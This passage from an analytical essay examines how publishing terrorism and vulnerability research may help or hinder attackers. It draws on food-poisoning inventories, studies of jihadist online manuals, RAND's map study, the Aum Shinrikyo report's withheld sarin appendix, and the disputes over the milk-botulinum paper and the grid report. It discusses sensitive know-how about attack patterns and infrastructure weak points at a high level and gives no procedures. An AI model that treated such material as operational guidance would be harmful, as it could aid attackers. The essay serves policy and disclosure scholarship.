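Publicity has also influenced less ambitious criminals. *Contextual Factors Among Indiscriminate or Large Attacks on Food or Water Supplies* (Brainard and Hunter, 2016) lists 308 actual or threatened poisonings between 1946 and mid-2015, 224 of food and 84 of water. It identifies probable copycats and some "faddish" choices of contaminant, such as HIV in the 1990s. All four food incidents involving HIV were extortion attempts, and none is known to have made anyone ill. The numbers are small, but in these cases publicity seems to have affected people's threats more than their capabilities.

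### Instructions and practice

Someone who already has the idea may look for instructions next. In the 2000s, many commentators believed that the internet could replace terrorist training camps. Kenney challenged this view in *Beyond the Internet* (2010) by distinguishing *techne* from *mētis*. *Techne* is technical knowledge that can be broken into steps and written down. *Mētis* is close to tacit knowledge, and much of it is local. For example, learning to drive in a quiet village does not prepare someone well enough to drive in the centre of Naples. Kenney argued that militants could share plenty of *techne* online but very little *mētis*, and that this was one likely reason al-Qaeda had not made more use of the internet for training.

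He describes fieldwork on the subject in *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), an article for the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice. Over five months in Britain and Spain, he interviewed militants, including former Guantánamo detainees, and dozens of police and intelligence officials. He compares two British plots. Medical doctors were behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007. The men who bombed London's transport system in 2005 were petty criminals with much less education, yet their attack killed 56 people, including themselves. Two of them had trained in Pakistan, and they all knew Britain well enough to travel and buy materials without the police stopping them.

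The Madrid bombers relied on contacts from the drug trade, including a former miner who gave them access to explosives. Experience gained elsewhere was less useful. Al-Qaeda originally chose two veterans of its Afghan camps as pilots for the 11 September 2001 attacks, but they struggled even to rent a flat in California. The group replaced them with men who had lived in Germany for years.

The need for practice also gives the police a chance to intervene, because people who rehearse an attack risk being noticed. To help keep their camps secret, some trainers let students fire a weapon or set off a bomb only on the last day of a course, so the students leave with little skill.

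Kenney's cases fit his theory, but they are few and differ in several respects at once. The doctors lacked the London bombers' training, and they may also have lacked their contacts or luck. The cases don't show how much a good manual would help someone who already had an experienced teacher. AI researchers can measure uplift in trials with volunteers, but terrorism researchers couldn't ethically run a trial that gave a manual to some would-be bombers and not others.

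In *The Internet*, Stenersen (2008) examined what militants could find online. The most comprehensive jihadist collection contained about 300 Arabic documents, some 10,000 pages, and its homepage had recorded more than 390,000 visits by April 2007. Almost everything she found came from open sources, including US Army field manuals. She came across two restricted documents, one of which was an Iraqi manual that the US government had declassified and put online.

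Manuals were abundant, but their quality was unreliable. Activists with no experience compiled manuals without being able to tell whether the contents were correct, and their readers were often no better at spotting mistakes. Most of the online "experts" seemed to have little or no practical experience. Only 3.9% of discussion threads in one of the largest forums were in the section on equipment and training. Even a prominent strategist who urged followers to train at home from online manuals wanted an experienced chemist to supervise any work with live explosives.

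Stenersen concluded that the internet was a "resource bank" for sympathisers rather than a virtual training camp. The Madrid bombers had downloaded an online course in preparing for jihad, but it was one of many documents on their computers, and she doubts it had much influence on the bombers. She also cites Petter Nesser, who studied jihadist cells in Europe from the late 1990s onwards and found at most one that had developed its abilities entirely online.

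Other research is less comforting. According to *Improved terrorist practical learning potentials from internet-based platforms*, jihadist training material became better at teaching over ten years, which made self-study easier, especially for people acting alone. *'Bomb-Making for Beginners'* (2013) examined online courses run by al-Qaeda sympathisers and found that many people showed interest but few took an active part. Conway, Parker and Looney report that scholars disagree about whether the instructional magazines jihadist groups publish online help attackers. Many think they do, while sceptics reply that the instructions are full of errors and that bomb-making requires hands-on training. Holbrook (2015) likewise distinguishes online learning as propagandists describe it from the obstacles individuals face in practice.

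Both sides could be right about different attacks. The need for practice is a much stronger barrier to building a complicated weapon than to using a crude method, so evidence about failed bomb-makers is of little use in judging the risk from simpler violence.

Stenersen noticed similar weapons forums on American right-wing extremist websites, and comparisons of offenders suggest that right-wing extremists have learned online more often than jihadists have. But learning online usually means using forums and manuals, so these findings do not show that right-wing extremists read scholarship as closely as al-Maqdisi's circle did.

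Instructions add little when the reader can easily find them elsewhere. After the London bombings of July 2005, New York's police commissioner, Raymond Kelly, held a briefing on the ordinary materials the bombers had used, hoping to make people more vigilant. British officials called the disclosure unhelpful. Terrorism Focus' *For Mujahideen, bomb-making information readily accessible online* (2005) considered the dispute largely irrelevant, because users of jihadist forums could already read about the materials there. That argument is fair for people who used those forums, but weaker for someone who had never visited one and heard about the method on the evening news.

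Physical access may be a greater obstacle than knowledge. Brainard and Hunter catalogued 140 food incidents in which victims consumed the contaminant and 35 water incidents in which they clearly did. Most of these attacks depended on opportunity, above all access to a dangerous substance. The perpetrators mostly used whatever was available, often a product on general sale. Brainard and Hunter also cite a study that credited limits on public access to rat poison in China with reducing poisonings there, even though the limits did not remove anyone's knowledge of how to use it.

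This evidence applies only partly to terrorism. Political motives accounted for 36 of the 224 food incidents and 45 of the 84 water incidents. Many of the others involved extortion, personal malice or business rivalry. The inventory also does not record what the perpetrators had read, so it cannot show directly whether information or access mattered more.

### Maps and targets

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US federal agencies removed maps and other geographic data from their public websites. The government's mapping agency, now called the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, asked RAND how much such data could help an attacker. In *Mapping the Risks* (2004), John Baker, Beth Lachman and colleagues first worked through hypothetical attacks to establish what information an attacker would need. They then searched 465 federal sources and selected 629 datasets that seemed likely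 to contain sensitive information about important sites, such as power plants and dams. They graded each dataset by how useful it would be to an attacker and how easily the attacker could get the same information elsewhere.

| RAND's assessment | Datasets | Share of the 629 |
|---|---|---|
| Seemed relevant at first glance | 493 | 78.4% |
| Potentially useful to an attacker | 36 | 5.7% |
| Potentially useful and hard to find elsewhere | 4 | 0.6% |
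| Essential to an attack | 0 | 0% |

The number fell from 493 to 36 because the second judgement drew on colleagues who had studied what attackers need. RAND's specialists in geographic data made the first judgement alone, before considering those needs, and saw possible relevance in more than three-quarters of the files. An author or journal editor with no background in security could easily make the same mistake.

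An attacker who only wants to know where a power plant is can use a road map or a phone book. RAND researchers also found details of important sites in company publications, on local government websites and on hobbyists' personal pages. According to *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004), RAND's press release for the study, attackers would probably need more detailed and up-to-date information, which they could get more easily by visiting the site or from other sources. A group that cannot learn enough about one site may also choose another site or a different type of attack, so withholding a single dataset will seldom stop it.

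RAND identified 39 datasets that agencies had withdrawn or put behind passwords since the attacks. These included all four that were both potentially useful to attackers and hard to find elsewhere. The other 35 did not seem significant, and removing them did some harm, because people use geographic data to prepare for natural disasters and to learn about environmental hazards near their homes. RAND recommended that agencies weigh such harm before restricting any data that met both criteria.

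The study has important limits. The researchers had to infer what attackers would want, and they could not open two of the four most sensitive datasets, which were password-protected. They also left out new information that someone might create by combining several sources, as vulnerability studies often do. They explicitly declined to conclude that federal data gave attackers no special benefit.

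They also distinguished between choosing a target, for which public information was plentiful, and planning an attack on it, for which public information was relatively scarce. Planning could require knowledge of a site's internal layout, weaknesses and security routines. The low figure of 0.6% is therefore reassuring about most maps, but much less so about publishing an analysis of a particular facility's weaknesses.

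### How defenders work

Militants learn a good deal about the police from arrests. Stenersen describes forum participants who did not need research papers to become cautious. After the authorities tracked down several forum members, Stenersen reports, participants assumed that the forums were under surveillance. Administrators deleted email addresses and closed discussions about how to join the fighting. One explosives instructor told his audience that he would use only material the enemy had known about for more than 20 years.

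Research can add to what attackers know, but defenders sometimes need it to be public. Kenney's article for the National Institute of Justice describes everyday signs that may reveal a bomb-making laboratory to an observant police officer. A plotter could read it and try to hide those signs. But the officers most likely to notice the signs are on ordinary neighbourhood patrols, and advice shared with so many officers would not stay secret for long.

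Keeping quiet also has drawbacks. Brainard and Hunter could not determine how well health authorities had responded to poisonings because few detailed assessments had been published. They suggest this is because most incidents were too small to attract much interest, and because attackers might learn too much about vulnerabilities from an account of what went wrong. Peer-reviewed journals had covered only 21 of the 308 incidents, even in part. Health officials preparing for another poisoning therefore have little published evidence on which responses work.

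### What the record leaves out

Captured documents are the best evidence of what militants read, but they seldom show what effect the reading had. A file on a seized computer may have shaped a plot, or its owner may never have opened it. Al-Zawahiri's message is an exception because he explained how he had used his sources, but he was describing the start of a project that produced no weapon.

Researchers also know far more about plots that failed than about plots that people abandoned. A failed attack leads to arrests, trials and sometimes interviews. Someone who reads about a weapon, briefly tries to make it and gives up usually leaves no trace. The same is true of someone who learns from a scientific paper how difficult the work would be and never starts. The record therefore misses some people whom publication encouraged and some whom it put off. Brainard and Hunter add that many threats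 probably never become public, and that some apparent accidents may have been deliberate poisonings.

The benefits of publication are even harder to measure, and nobody has counted the attacks it has prevented. A researcher would have to show that someone read a study, fixed a weakness because of it, and so stopped an attack that would otherwise have succeeded. China's limits on rat poison are one of the few cases with any evidence of a protective effect, but that effect came from controlling a product, and nobody knows how much published research contributed to the decision.

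## How have researchers written about weapons and attack instructions?

The effects of publication are hard to measure, so researchers who write about weapons have little evidence about how much detail is too much. Few have written down a rule, so readers have to infer their practice from their studies. An omission that looks like caution may have another cause, such as lack of space.

### Counting plots

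In a 2014 article in Perspectives on Terrorism, a free online journal, Petter Nesser and Anne Stenersen surveyed how jihadists planned attacks in Western Europe. They collected 122 plots from 1994 to 2013, including many that the police stopped, because most existing databases did not systematically cover failed or foiled plots. For each plot they recorded the types of weapon, attack and target. They based their figures on the 93 well-documented plots and used the 29 vaguer ones as a check. If a method did not appear even in the vaguer cases, jihadists in Europe had probably seldom considered it.

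The article mostly reports trends. Home-made bombs featured in 78% of plots in 2001–2007 and 65% in 2008–2013, while the share involving knives or firearms rose from 7.3% to 33%. Six plots in the earlier period involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and none did in the later one. The article names families of explosives and occasionally gives the quantity that police seized, but it does not explain how to make a device. Nesser and Stenersen say they left out details of individual plots for lack of space. They refer readers to their online dataset, where each entry cites a news report or other source.

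Researchers sometimes had to include technical information. Nesser and Stenersen wanted to know whether new bomb-making techniques reached Europe through the internet or through training. Jihadists in Europe first used one type of device in 2005, but instructions for it did not appear online until 2010. The plots that used it in between had links to training in Pakistan. This is good evidence that the internet did not introduce the technique. Nesser and Stenersen could not have found this evidence in a dataset that called every device a "bomb", but they needed only the type of device and the dates, not an explanation of how the device worked.

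### Withholding an appendix

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study of the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, explicitly left out material for security reasons. The study, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, examined the cult's chemical and biological programmes. The researchers interviewed and corresponded with former leaders, some of them on death row.

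Danzig and colleagues explain in their preface, which also appears in the Japanese second edition, *オウム真理教* (2012), that they did not want to improve terrorists' understanding of the subject. After consulting several advisers, they made some details vague and withheld others, notably an appendix on how the cult made the nerve agent sarin. They hoped they had struck the right balance between preparing people for future attacks and not assisting attackers. Suitable readers can request the withheld material from the Center.

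This approach combines redaction with controlled access and tells readers that something is missing. Readers had no such notice when an official checked the British research centre's papers before submission. The preface still does not specify who counts as a suitable reader or which details the authors blurred, so a reader who finds a vague sentence about the cult's methods may not know whether the authors obscured it or had no better information.

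They still published a great deal. Their ten main findings include that the biological programme failed while the chemical one achieved more than the subway attack revealed, that accidents did not deter the cult, and that even intermittent police attention seriously disrupted the work. A small leadership group did most of the work itself, which helped keep the programmes secret but cut them off from people with useful skills. Police and intelligence agencies can use these findings without knowing how the cult made its weapons.

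### Omissions for other reasons

In *Does Intent Equal Capability?*, a 2005 article in the *Nonproliferation Review*, Salama and Hansell set out to assess whether the weapons instructions in al-Qaeda's manuals were valid. They excluded the group's ability to attack chemical and nuclear plants, and the alleged weaknesses of American industries. A cautious author might avoid both subjects, but Salama and Hansell say only that these were beyond the scope of the research and that attacks on such plants deserved a separate, in-depth investigation.

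Other authors publish more operational detail. Turner, Marinconz and Shimp (2025), who work in emergency medicine, recount in *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* how members of a religious commune in Oregon obtained and grew bacteria, then spread them in restaurant food, making 751 people ill. They drew on published books and articles, so they probably revealed little that was new, but they collected the steps in one short, freely available paper. They did not need that much detail to warn that small groups can carry out small attacks.

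| Work | What it prints | What it leaves out | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesser and Stenersen | Trends in weapons, attacks and targets | Details of individual plots | Lack of space |
| Salama and Hansell | A history of al-Qaeda's interest in these weapons and an assessment of its instructions | Attacks on chemical and nuclear plants, and industrial weaknesses | Beyond the scope of the research |
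| Danzig and colleagues | The history of Aum's programmes and the reasons for their successes and failures | The appendix on making sarin, and some other details | To avoid helping terrorists |
| Turner and colleagues | A detailed account of one attack | The specific errors in online weapons manuals | None |

Only Danzig and colleagues give security as their reason. Four works are too few to represent the field, but they show why a scholar can't learn a norm just by imitating published papers. Nesser and Stenersen left out plot details for lack of space, but a student who read their work might conclude that such details are too dangerous to print.

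Review before publication does not necessarily fill this gap. In 2014, the editors of Perspectives on Terrorism told readers that outside referees fully reviewed its articles, while research notes and other content went through internal editorial review. Peer review of this kind mainly checks scholarship, so a referee who is asked whether a study is accurate and original may never consider how an attacker could use it.

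The people who read drafts for Danzig and colleagues included staff of the FBI, the US National Security Council and RAND, all acting in a personal capacity. Danzig was also a former Secretary of the Navy. A doctoral student worried about whether a paragraph is safe to publish is unlikely to have contacts like these.

### When a manual is wrong

Suppose newspapers have described a weapons manual circulating on extremist websites as a grave threat, but a researcher finds that it cannot work because one step contains a mistake. The researcher could calm the public by announcing that the manual doesn't work, and could help a court judge how dangerous a defendant who followed it was. But the manual's users would also learn that they need to correct it or find a better one.

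How much readers learn from an announcement that instructions are faulty depends on how specific it is. For example, one recipe on a bread website might leave out the yeast. A reviewer who says that many of the site's recipes are unreliable tells a baker little about what to fix. If the reviewer says that this recipe fails, the baker can compare it with others. If the reviewer adds that the dough will not rise, the baker can probably guess what is missing.

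Salama and Hansell had good reason to assess al-Qaeda's instructions in public. Most reports linking the group to such materials were uncorroborated and largely speculative, and few published studies had tested whether the instructions had any merit. But an assessment that separates sound instructions from unsound ones can also help the people who want to use them. Stenersen had found that the people who compiled online manuals, and the people who read them, often could not spot the mistakes themselves.

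The case for saying nothing is that the mistake already protects people without further effort. Anyone who follows the manual wastes time and money and may attract police attention. The researcher can publish the correction later but can't withdraw it once it is out. Silence is especially sensible when few people have heard of the manual, because even a warning that it doesn't work would advertise it.

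Real examples are hard to identify because there is nothing to cite when a researcher keeps quiet. The withheld sarin appendix is a partial example, since general readers cannot see the cult's production method, including any mistakes in it. Delayed publication is even harder to interpret. Turner and colleagues cite a report on the Oregon poisonings that appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in 1997, thirteen years after the attack. They do not explain the delay, which may have had nothing to do with security.

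False stories also go uncorrected when researchers stay silent. The article *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons* argues that the cult's biological work failed completely after considerable time and expense, and documents "gross and gratuitous misinformation" about it. Meanwhile, the subway attack had strongly influenced American security policy, and the United States was implementing billion-dollar plans against chemical and biological terrorism. A government that believes a failed programme nearly succeeded may spend its money on the wrong defences.

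A researcher can say that instructions are poor without explaining why. Turner and colleagues, for example, repeat another study's judgement that many online manuals on biological and chemical weapons are "amateurish" and often contain "directly incorrect information". They do not identify the manuals or the errors, so the statement gives the manuals' users almost no help in correcting them.

Pointing out the poor quality of attack manuals may not reassure anyone. Turner and colleagues still treat the growing circulation of these manuals as a sign that the threat is increasing. They could be right, because more manuals may mean more interest, even if the manuals are bad.

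Readers also have to take an unexplained verdict on trust, and experts make mistakes. In 2014 Nesser and Stenersen discussed a jihadist magazine's suggestion that its readers use vehicles as weapons, and judged the method generally unsuitable for killing more than a very few people. In July 2016 a man killed 86 people in Nice by driving a lorry into a crowd. Because Nesser and Stenersen had given their reasoning, readers could at least have questioned it, which nobody outside the research team could have done with an unexplained verdict.

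Attackers may also distrust a published judgment that a manual does not work. Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that after the cult's biological attacks kept failing, its leader, Shoko Asahara, decided that the United States had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their efforts. Bleek thinks the theory is unlikely, but someone who believes it could also dismiss such a judgment as a bluff.

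Scholars have explained in some detail why Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme failed. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau 2001), published in the field journal *Studies in Conflict and Terrorism*, concluded that mass-casualty bioterrorism was considerably harder than many people had alleged. Danzig and colleagues later set out several possible technical causes. Bleek, who had worked on the early stages of their project, traces the programme from acquiring the organisms to releasing them. He thinks it most likely failed because the cult never obtained or isolated the bacteria it needed for botulinum toxin, and never obtained a virulent strain of anthrax.

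Explanations like these show defenders which obstacles are worth preserving, and can also reveal mistakes by the authorities. Bleek recounts that neighbours complained of a foul smell from a cult building in 1993 and that police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack in 1995. If Bleek had written only that the programme failed, police forces could not have learned from the account that they needed to test suspicious samples sooner.

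The danger is that a later group could use a list of reasons for failure as a list of things to fix. Bleek warns that Aum's troubles came as much from incompetence as from the difficulty of the task, and that a later group might be more competent. He also gives a reason to think that a list would be of limited help to such a group. Aum faced so many separate obstacles that after overcoming one it would probably have run into the next, and several required tacit knowledge.

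Some explanations avoid technique altogether. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* attributes the cult's engineering problems to fantastical thinking, ideological constraints, and capricious leadership. A rival group could in theory try to learn from this, but replacing a capricious leader would be harder than correcting a faulty instruction.

These studies explain why an organisation failed, and they appeared after the police had arrested its leaders. A manual in circulation is a harder case, because people may still be using it and one sentence explaining its flaw might let them correct it. Researchers should usually publish a judgement on the manuals as a whole, without singling one out, and give the reason privately to the police or to a court's technical experts. A second specialist should check the reasoning before either step. A public explanation is safer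 when reading cannot overcome the obstacle, such as a lack of practical skill or of access to a tightly controlled material.

### Pattern and outcome, not procedure

The more cautious of these works imply a norm that none of them states as a rule. Under this norm, authors report the pattern of an attack, such as the type of weapon, the size of the group and the kind of target. They also report its outcome, including whether it worked and who stopped it, but leave out the steps that a reader could follow.

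This norm does little to hinder the replication of statistical work. Another scholar can open Nesser and Stenersen's dataset, read the cited news reports and dispute how they classified a plot. For example, when plotters had considered several weapons or targets without choosing between them, Nesser and Stenersen counted them all, which they admit may inflate some categories.

A technical history is harder to check. Danzig and colleagues could not record their interviews with Aum prisoners, which lasted no more than an hour each, and only two members of the team spoke Japanese. Outsiders have no recordings to consult and must ask permission to see the sarin appendix. In the second edition, after further interviews, the team withdrew its earlier view that the cult's large-scale production process had yielded a small amount of sarin. It now concluded that the cult had made considerable quantities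 in the laboratory but had never achieved factory production. The team corrected the error because it could go back to the people involved, which most readers could not do.

The norm of leaving out procedures also fails to contain attention hazards, because describing a pattern of attacks can still give someone the idea. Nesser and Stenersen acknowledge that media discussion of novel plans could give ideas to future terrorists, and then describe several such plans. They had a fair reason, since they were trying to forecast attacks for people who might prevent them, and the plans had already appeared in the press or in jihadist publications.

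Outcomes can guide an attacker's choices too. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) covered the Aum report's conclusion that chemical weapons were more accessible to terrorists than biological ones. Officials need that comparison to decide where to spend money, but it also helps attackers choose a weapon faster, much as public warnings had drawn al-Zawahiri's attention to biological weapons. The comparison was already fairly obvious, though, since it was well known that the cult had killed people in Tokyo with a chemical weapon.

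In Nesser and Stenersen's data, 14 of the 20 plots by a single person reached the point of attack, whereas the authorities stopped most group plots. The figure may overstate how often lone plotters get that far, because those who give up early may never be noticed and so never enter the dataset. Authors who explain this limitation beside such a figure can improve the scholarship and reduce the risk that a plotter takes it as advice to work alone.

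3D-printed firearms make it hard to separate pattern from procedure in another way, because much of the procedure is in a digital design file that a printer can follow directly. Naming a design may therefore give readers a search term for the instructions, even if the article contains no technical detail. A study of trends would usually need only to count cases and report whether the weapons worked, and the author could share the design names with police and other researchers instead of publishing them. Withholding the names helps less once a design is famous, and it makes the study harder to check, because two scholars cannot easily tell whether they are counting the same weapon.

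The norm of leaving out procedural steps gives the most protection when an attack is difficult, because those steps are the hard part. It gives almost none when naming the method is enough to describe the attack. Knives and firearms featured in a third of the well-documented European plots after 2008, and a knife attack involves hardly any procedure to leave out.

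## What happened when governments objected to studies of vulnerabilities?

Dangerous details are harder to leave out of a vulnerability study than out of a history of an attack, because the weak point is the study's finding. In two American cases, government departments thought a study revealed too much. In 2005 the health department asked a scientific journal not to publish a model of an attack on the milk supply, but the journal published it after a four-week delay. In 2008 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) classified an entire report on terrorism and the electricity grid, which the public could not read until 2012. Both texts came from the US National Academies, private institutions that advise the government on science.

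### The editors' statement of 2003

By the time of the milk dispute, leading journals had already agreed on a general rule. In January 2003, after a workshop on science and security in Washington, 32 editors, scientists and officials signed the Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003). The signatories included the editors of *Nature*, *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They agreed that some information was too dangerous to publish, although they could not "capture it with lists or definitions". If an editor concluded that a paper's potential harm outweighed its benefits, "the paper should be modified, or not be published". They also promised to print enough detail for other scientists to repeat the work, but an editor who cuts a dangerous method may have to break that promise.

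In *Dual-use results and scientific journals*, a talk he gave as editor of *Nature*, Campbell (2005) recalled that the FBI, the CIA and DHS had sent people to the 2003 meeting. They wanted scientists to regulate themselves and were not asking for tighter restrictions, but the possibility that Congress would act "loomed large". *Nature* then recruited confidential security advisers. Its editors did not think they could list every risk in advance, so they asked the advisers an open question about whether publication might be undesirable for security reasons. If *Nature* rejected a paper on those grounds, it would not normally warn anyone, so the authors could submit it to another journal.

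### The milk paper

Lawrence Wein, a professor of management science at Stanford University, and Yifan Liu, a graduate student, modelled what would happen if terrorists put botulinum toxin, a nerve poison, into the milk supply. They estimated how many people would fall ill under different assumptions about, for example, how soon someone detected the poison and how well pasteurisation worked. In the worst scenarios, hundreds of thousands fell ill or died. They also compared precautions, including better locks and testing each tanker's milk.

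According to CBS News' *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds*, Wein discussed the work in the autumn of 2004 with the dairy industry and with officials from the White House, DHS and the Department of Health and Human Services. A health official then asked for the paper. Wein sent it, heard nothing and assumed there was no problem. In Campbell's conflicting account, the department had advised against publication and Wein denied receiving an answer. People who report software flaws usually set a deadline for a reply, but nobody had done so here. *PNAS* gave the paper the security review that the editors had promised in 2003, and accepted it.

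The department approached the academy only after a reporter had contacted officials about the paper. Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary, called the paper a "road map for terrorists" and argued that it gave too much detail about weak points in the supply, processing and distribution of milk. He said that publishing it could have very serious consequences for health and national security. A spokesman later made the fair point that the department, not the academy, would have to deal with those consequences.

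By the time the request came, journalists already had copies of the paper, and on 30 May 2005 Wein described the scenario in the *New York Times*. Delaying publication could still keep the model's details out of the journal, but it could not stop the idea from spreading.

Academy and *PNAS* representatives met officials on 7 June. Three weeks later the journal published the paper online with an editorial by Bruce Alberts, the academy's president. He argued that the paper would not teach a terrorist anything useful about the minimum amount of toxin needed, and that its other relevant information was already on the web. He also thought publication could help the country defend itself. Many food protection guidelines were voluntary, so an informed public and state governments could help the federal government get every company to follow them. Wein made a similar argument in *Bioterror paper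 gets online* (Check, 2005), saying that the public could put pressure on policymakers who were slow to act.

Alberts's claim about the web is weaker than it sounds, because an AI model can combine scattered public facts into something new. RAND had left this possibility out of its study of public maps. Alberts's argument about the voluntary guidelines was stronger, because secrecy would have given a reluctant company one less reason to act.

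Officials also told the academy at the meetings that the industry had improved pasteurisation since the attacks of 2001. The paper did not include this, so the country was probably safer than Wein and Liu had calculated. Stanford's business school reported that Wein accepted their estimates might need to come down (Stanford GSB, 2005). The journal still published the paper "as originally accepted" (editorial, quoted in McCook, *PNAS publishes bioterror paper, after delay*), so readers had to learn about the improvement from Alberts.

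### Was the model right?

The department and the academy argued about whether the paper was dangerous, but Milton Leitenberg, an arms control researcher at the University of Maryland, thought it was wrong. He argued in *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply*, a collection of workshop papers from the National Academies, that Wein and Liu had assumed abilities that no known terrorist group possessed. A critique on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) likewise called the paper a mathematical model resting on a "thin supposition" about terrorists, not a road map.

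Wein and Liu had admitted that three of the model's inputs were each uncertain by several factors of ten. Leitenberg calculated that if all three erred in the same direction, the true death toll could be a billionth of the estimate, which would mean no deaths. This is an extreme case, since errors can also cancel out. Wein and Liu had claimed only to know roughly how many people could be poisoned, and said their estimate of how much toxin was needed was very poor. Newspapers were still likely to repeat the death toll without mentioning the uncertainty.

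Secrecy had contributed to at least one of the weaknesses. Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association wrote in the same collection that government scientists had studied this threat in the 1950s and judged it negligible, because pasteurisation destroyed nearly all the toxin. Later tests in milk gave the same result. Neither study was public, so Wein used results from tests on canned vegetables and soup. Detlefsen spoke for an industry that wanted to reassure its customers, and outsiders could not check the studies he cited. But if he was right, a researcher outside the government had little chance of accurately estimating how much toxin survived pasteurisation.

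Alberts expected critics to correct any mistakes in print. Leitenberg and a colleague had already offered *PNAS* a three-page critique to run beside the paper. The editor replied that the journal had no letters section, but that they could submit a full article for peer review. The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* did not print the critique either, and *Nature* never answered. Publishing a paper makes it possible for critics to correct it, but an editor who gives that as a reason to publish should also give critics space to respond.

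### What the dairy industry and regulators did

Few of the later safeguards can be traced to the paper. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had brought up the threat with the industry in 2002. Detlefsen writes that a government analysis soon after the 2001 attacks led to tamper-evident seals on tankers, staff screening and tighter control of entry to plants. David Acheson of the FDA wrote that companies had also made changes after a restricted government report in 2004.

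Public discussion made Wein's proposed test easier to judge. Wein thought that testing every tanker would add about a cent to the price of half a gallon of milk. Acheson pointed out that tankers made about a million trips a year, so a test with a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag 10,000 of them. DHS was paying to develop a faster and more accurate test. In 2012, *A Bioanalytical Platform for Simultaneous Detection and Quantification of Biological Toxins* described trials of a detection system in raw milk. Its developers chose raw milk because the scientific literature had discussed an attack on milk production.

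Acheson also acknowledged that the FDA then had no authority to regulate the security of the food supply, which supports Alberts's point about voluntary measures. The agency now has an Intentional Adulteration Rule, which *Algal Toxins, Food Safety, and Bioterrorism* discusses as part of American food defence. The rule came years later, and nothing in these accounts shows that the milk paper prompted it.

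### The grid report

DHS itself commissioned the study of the electricity grid. A committee led by the engineer Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University started work in autumn 2004 and finished three years later, using information from public sources. In the preface to the National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012), Morgan wrote that the committee had tried to tell decision-makers enough to act on without giving terrorists a "cookbook". It was therefore deliberately vague about some vulnerabilities and methods of attack.

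The contract required the council, which belongs to the National Academies, to submit the text to DHS for a security review. In August 2008, after long discussions about what the public could see, DHS classified all of it. The committee believed the text contained no restricted information. The council asked for the classification guidance behind the decision, but DHS did not provide it. In August 2010 the council formally requested a new review, and two years later DHS approved the report for release. The academies published it in November 2012.

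Ralph Cicerone and Charles Vest, the presidents of the academies of sciences and engineering, described the harm from the delay in a foreword. More than 90% of the American grid was in private hands and under state regulation, so most of the people who could strengthen it worked outside the federal government. Cicerone and Vest expected the report to be very useful to utilities and state and local officials. They argued that protecting the grid required openness, to speed up the use of existing technology and to develop new equipment. They also cited major blackouts in the American Southwest in 2011 and in India in 2012 as signs that the country needed the measures in the report.

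They did not claim that earlier publication would have prevented either blackout, and they did not estimate the harm from the delay. The report had already helped DHS focus its research on a recovery transformer, a smaller, more movable temporary replacement for the huge transformers that the grid depends on. According to the National Academies' *Electric Power Grid 'Inherently Vulnerable' to Terrorist Attacks* (2012), the department was developing and testing one with the power industry. Classification had allowed DHS to use the findings but kept the report from most of the grid's owners.

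The released text differed little from the one DHS had classified. DHS withheld several pages, which readers with a security clearance could still see, and Cicerone and Vest mention no other cuts. The academies planned a workshop on developments since 2007 instead of updating the report before its release, so the public received a five-year-old analysis. Nextgov's *Power grid hackers are of greater concern than influential report indicates* (2012) criticised the report's conclusion that cyberattacks probably could not cause lengthy blackouts. DHS officials told Nextgov that the risk from hackers had risen since the committee finished its work.

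DHS never publicly explained why it had classified the other pages or why it reversed that decision. FAS's *Academy Report on Electric Grid Withheld for Five Years* (2012) noted that the department had recently reviewed its 74 classification guides, revised 45 and cancelled 16. That review may have contributed to the reversal, but FAS gives no direct evidence that it did. Morgan later chaired another committee on long blackouts, including those caused by physical and cyber attacks, and Security Magazine covered its public report.

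### Why one delay lasted weeks and the other years

| | Milk paper | Grid report |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The journal and its academy | DHS, which had paid for the study |
| Evidence behind the decision | The department's objections, a meeting, and the academy's view of what was already public | Unknown, since DHS withheld its guidance |
| Delay | Four weeks | Five years from completion to publication |
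| Possible appeal | The department could object but left the decision to the academy | The council could ask DHS to review its own decision |
| Change to the text | None of substance | Several pages withheld |
| Use by defenders | Open to everyone, including the mistaken estimates | Mostly limited to government until 2012 |

The difference lay in the government's power over each text. The health department could only ask *PNAS* to hold the milk paper, while DHS had a contract that gave it the first look at the report by Morgan's committee and the authority to classify it. The danger of the texts does not explain the difference, since the committee had left out sensitive details before DHS saw the report, while Simonson complained that the milk paper contained too many.

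American policy also offered few options between those extremes. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* describes a 1985 presidential directive under which fundamental research is either open or classified, with "nothing in between". Classification is impractical once people without clearances have done the work and sent it to a journal. The grid report shows that a partial restriction can work when the government controls the review. If DHS had withheld only those pages in 2008, utilities could have had the rest four years earlier.

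Classification can keep findings from defenders even when officials want to share them. The FDA's first detailed assessments of weak points in the food supply were classified, so the agency could not readily give them to the food companies concerned. It had to train companies to do their own assessments.

In neither case was there an independent party to appeal to. Detlefsen favoured a proposal by the legal scholar Brian Gorman for a federal agency that would vet sensitive papers with scientists, hold them temporarily and give authors a hearing if the government wanted to classify them. The agency would have given both sides in the milk dispute a clear procedure, and it might have forced DHS to give reasons for classifying the grid report. But it would have had no power over foreign journals, and it could not have recalled copies already sent to colleagues or reporters.

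Four weeks was a reasonable delay for hearing the government's objections, but *PNAS* wasted much of the benefit by leaving the paper unchanged. It could have asked Wein and Liu to add the new information about pasteurisation, which would have made the paper more accurate without revealing another vulnerability.

### A paper mistaken for a plan of attack

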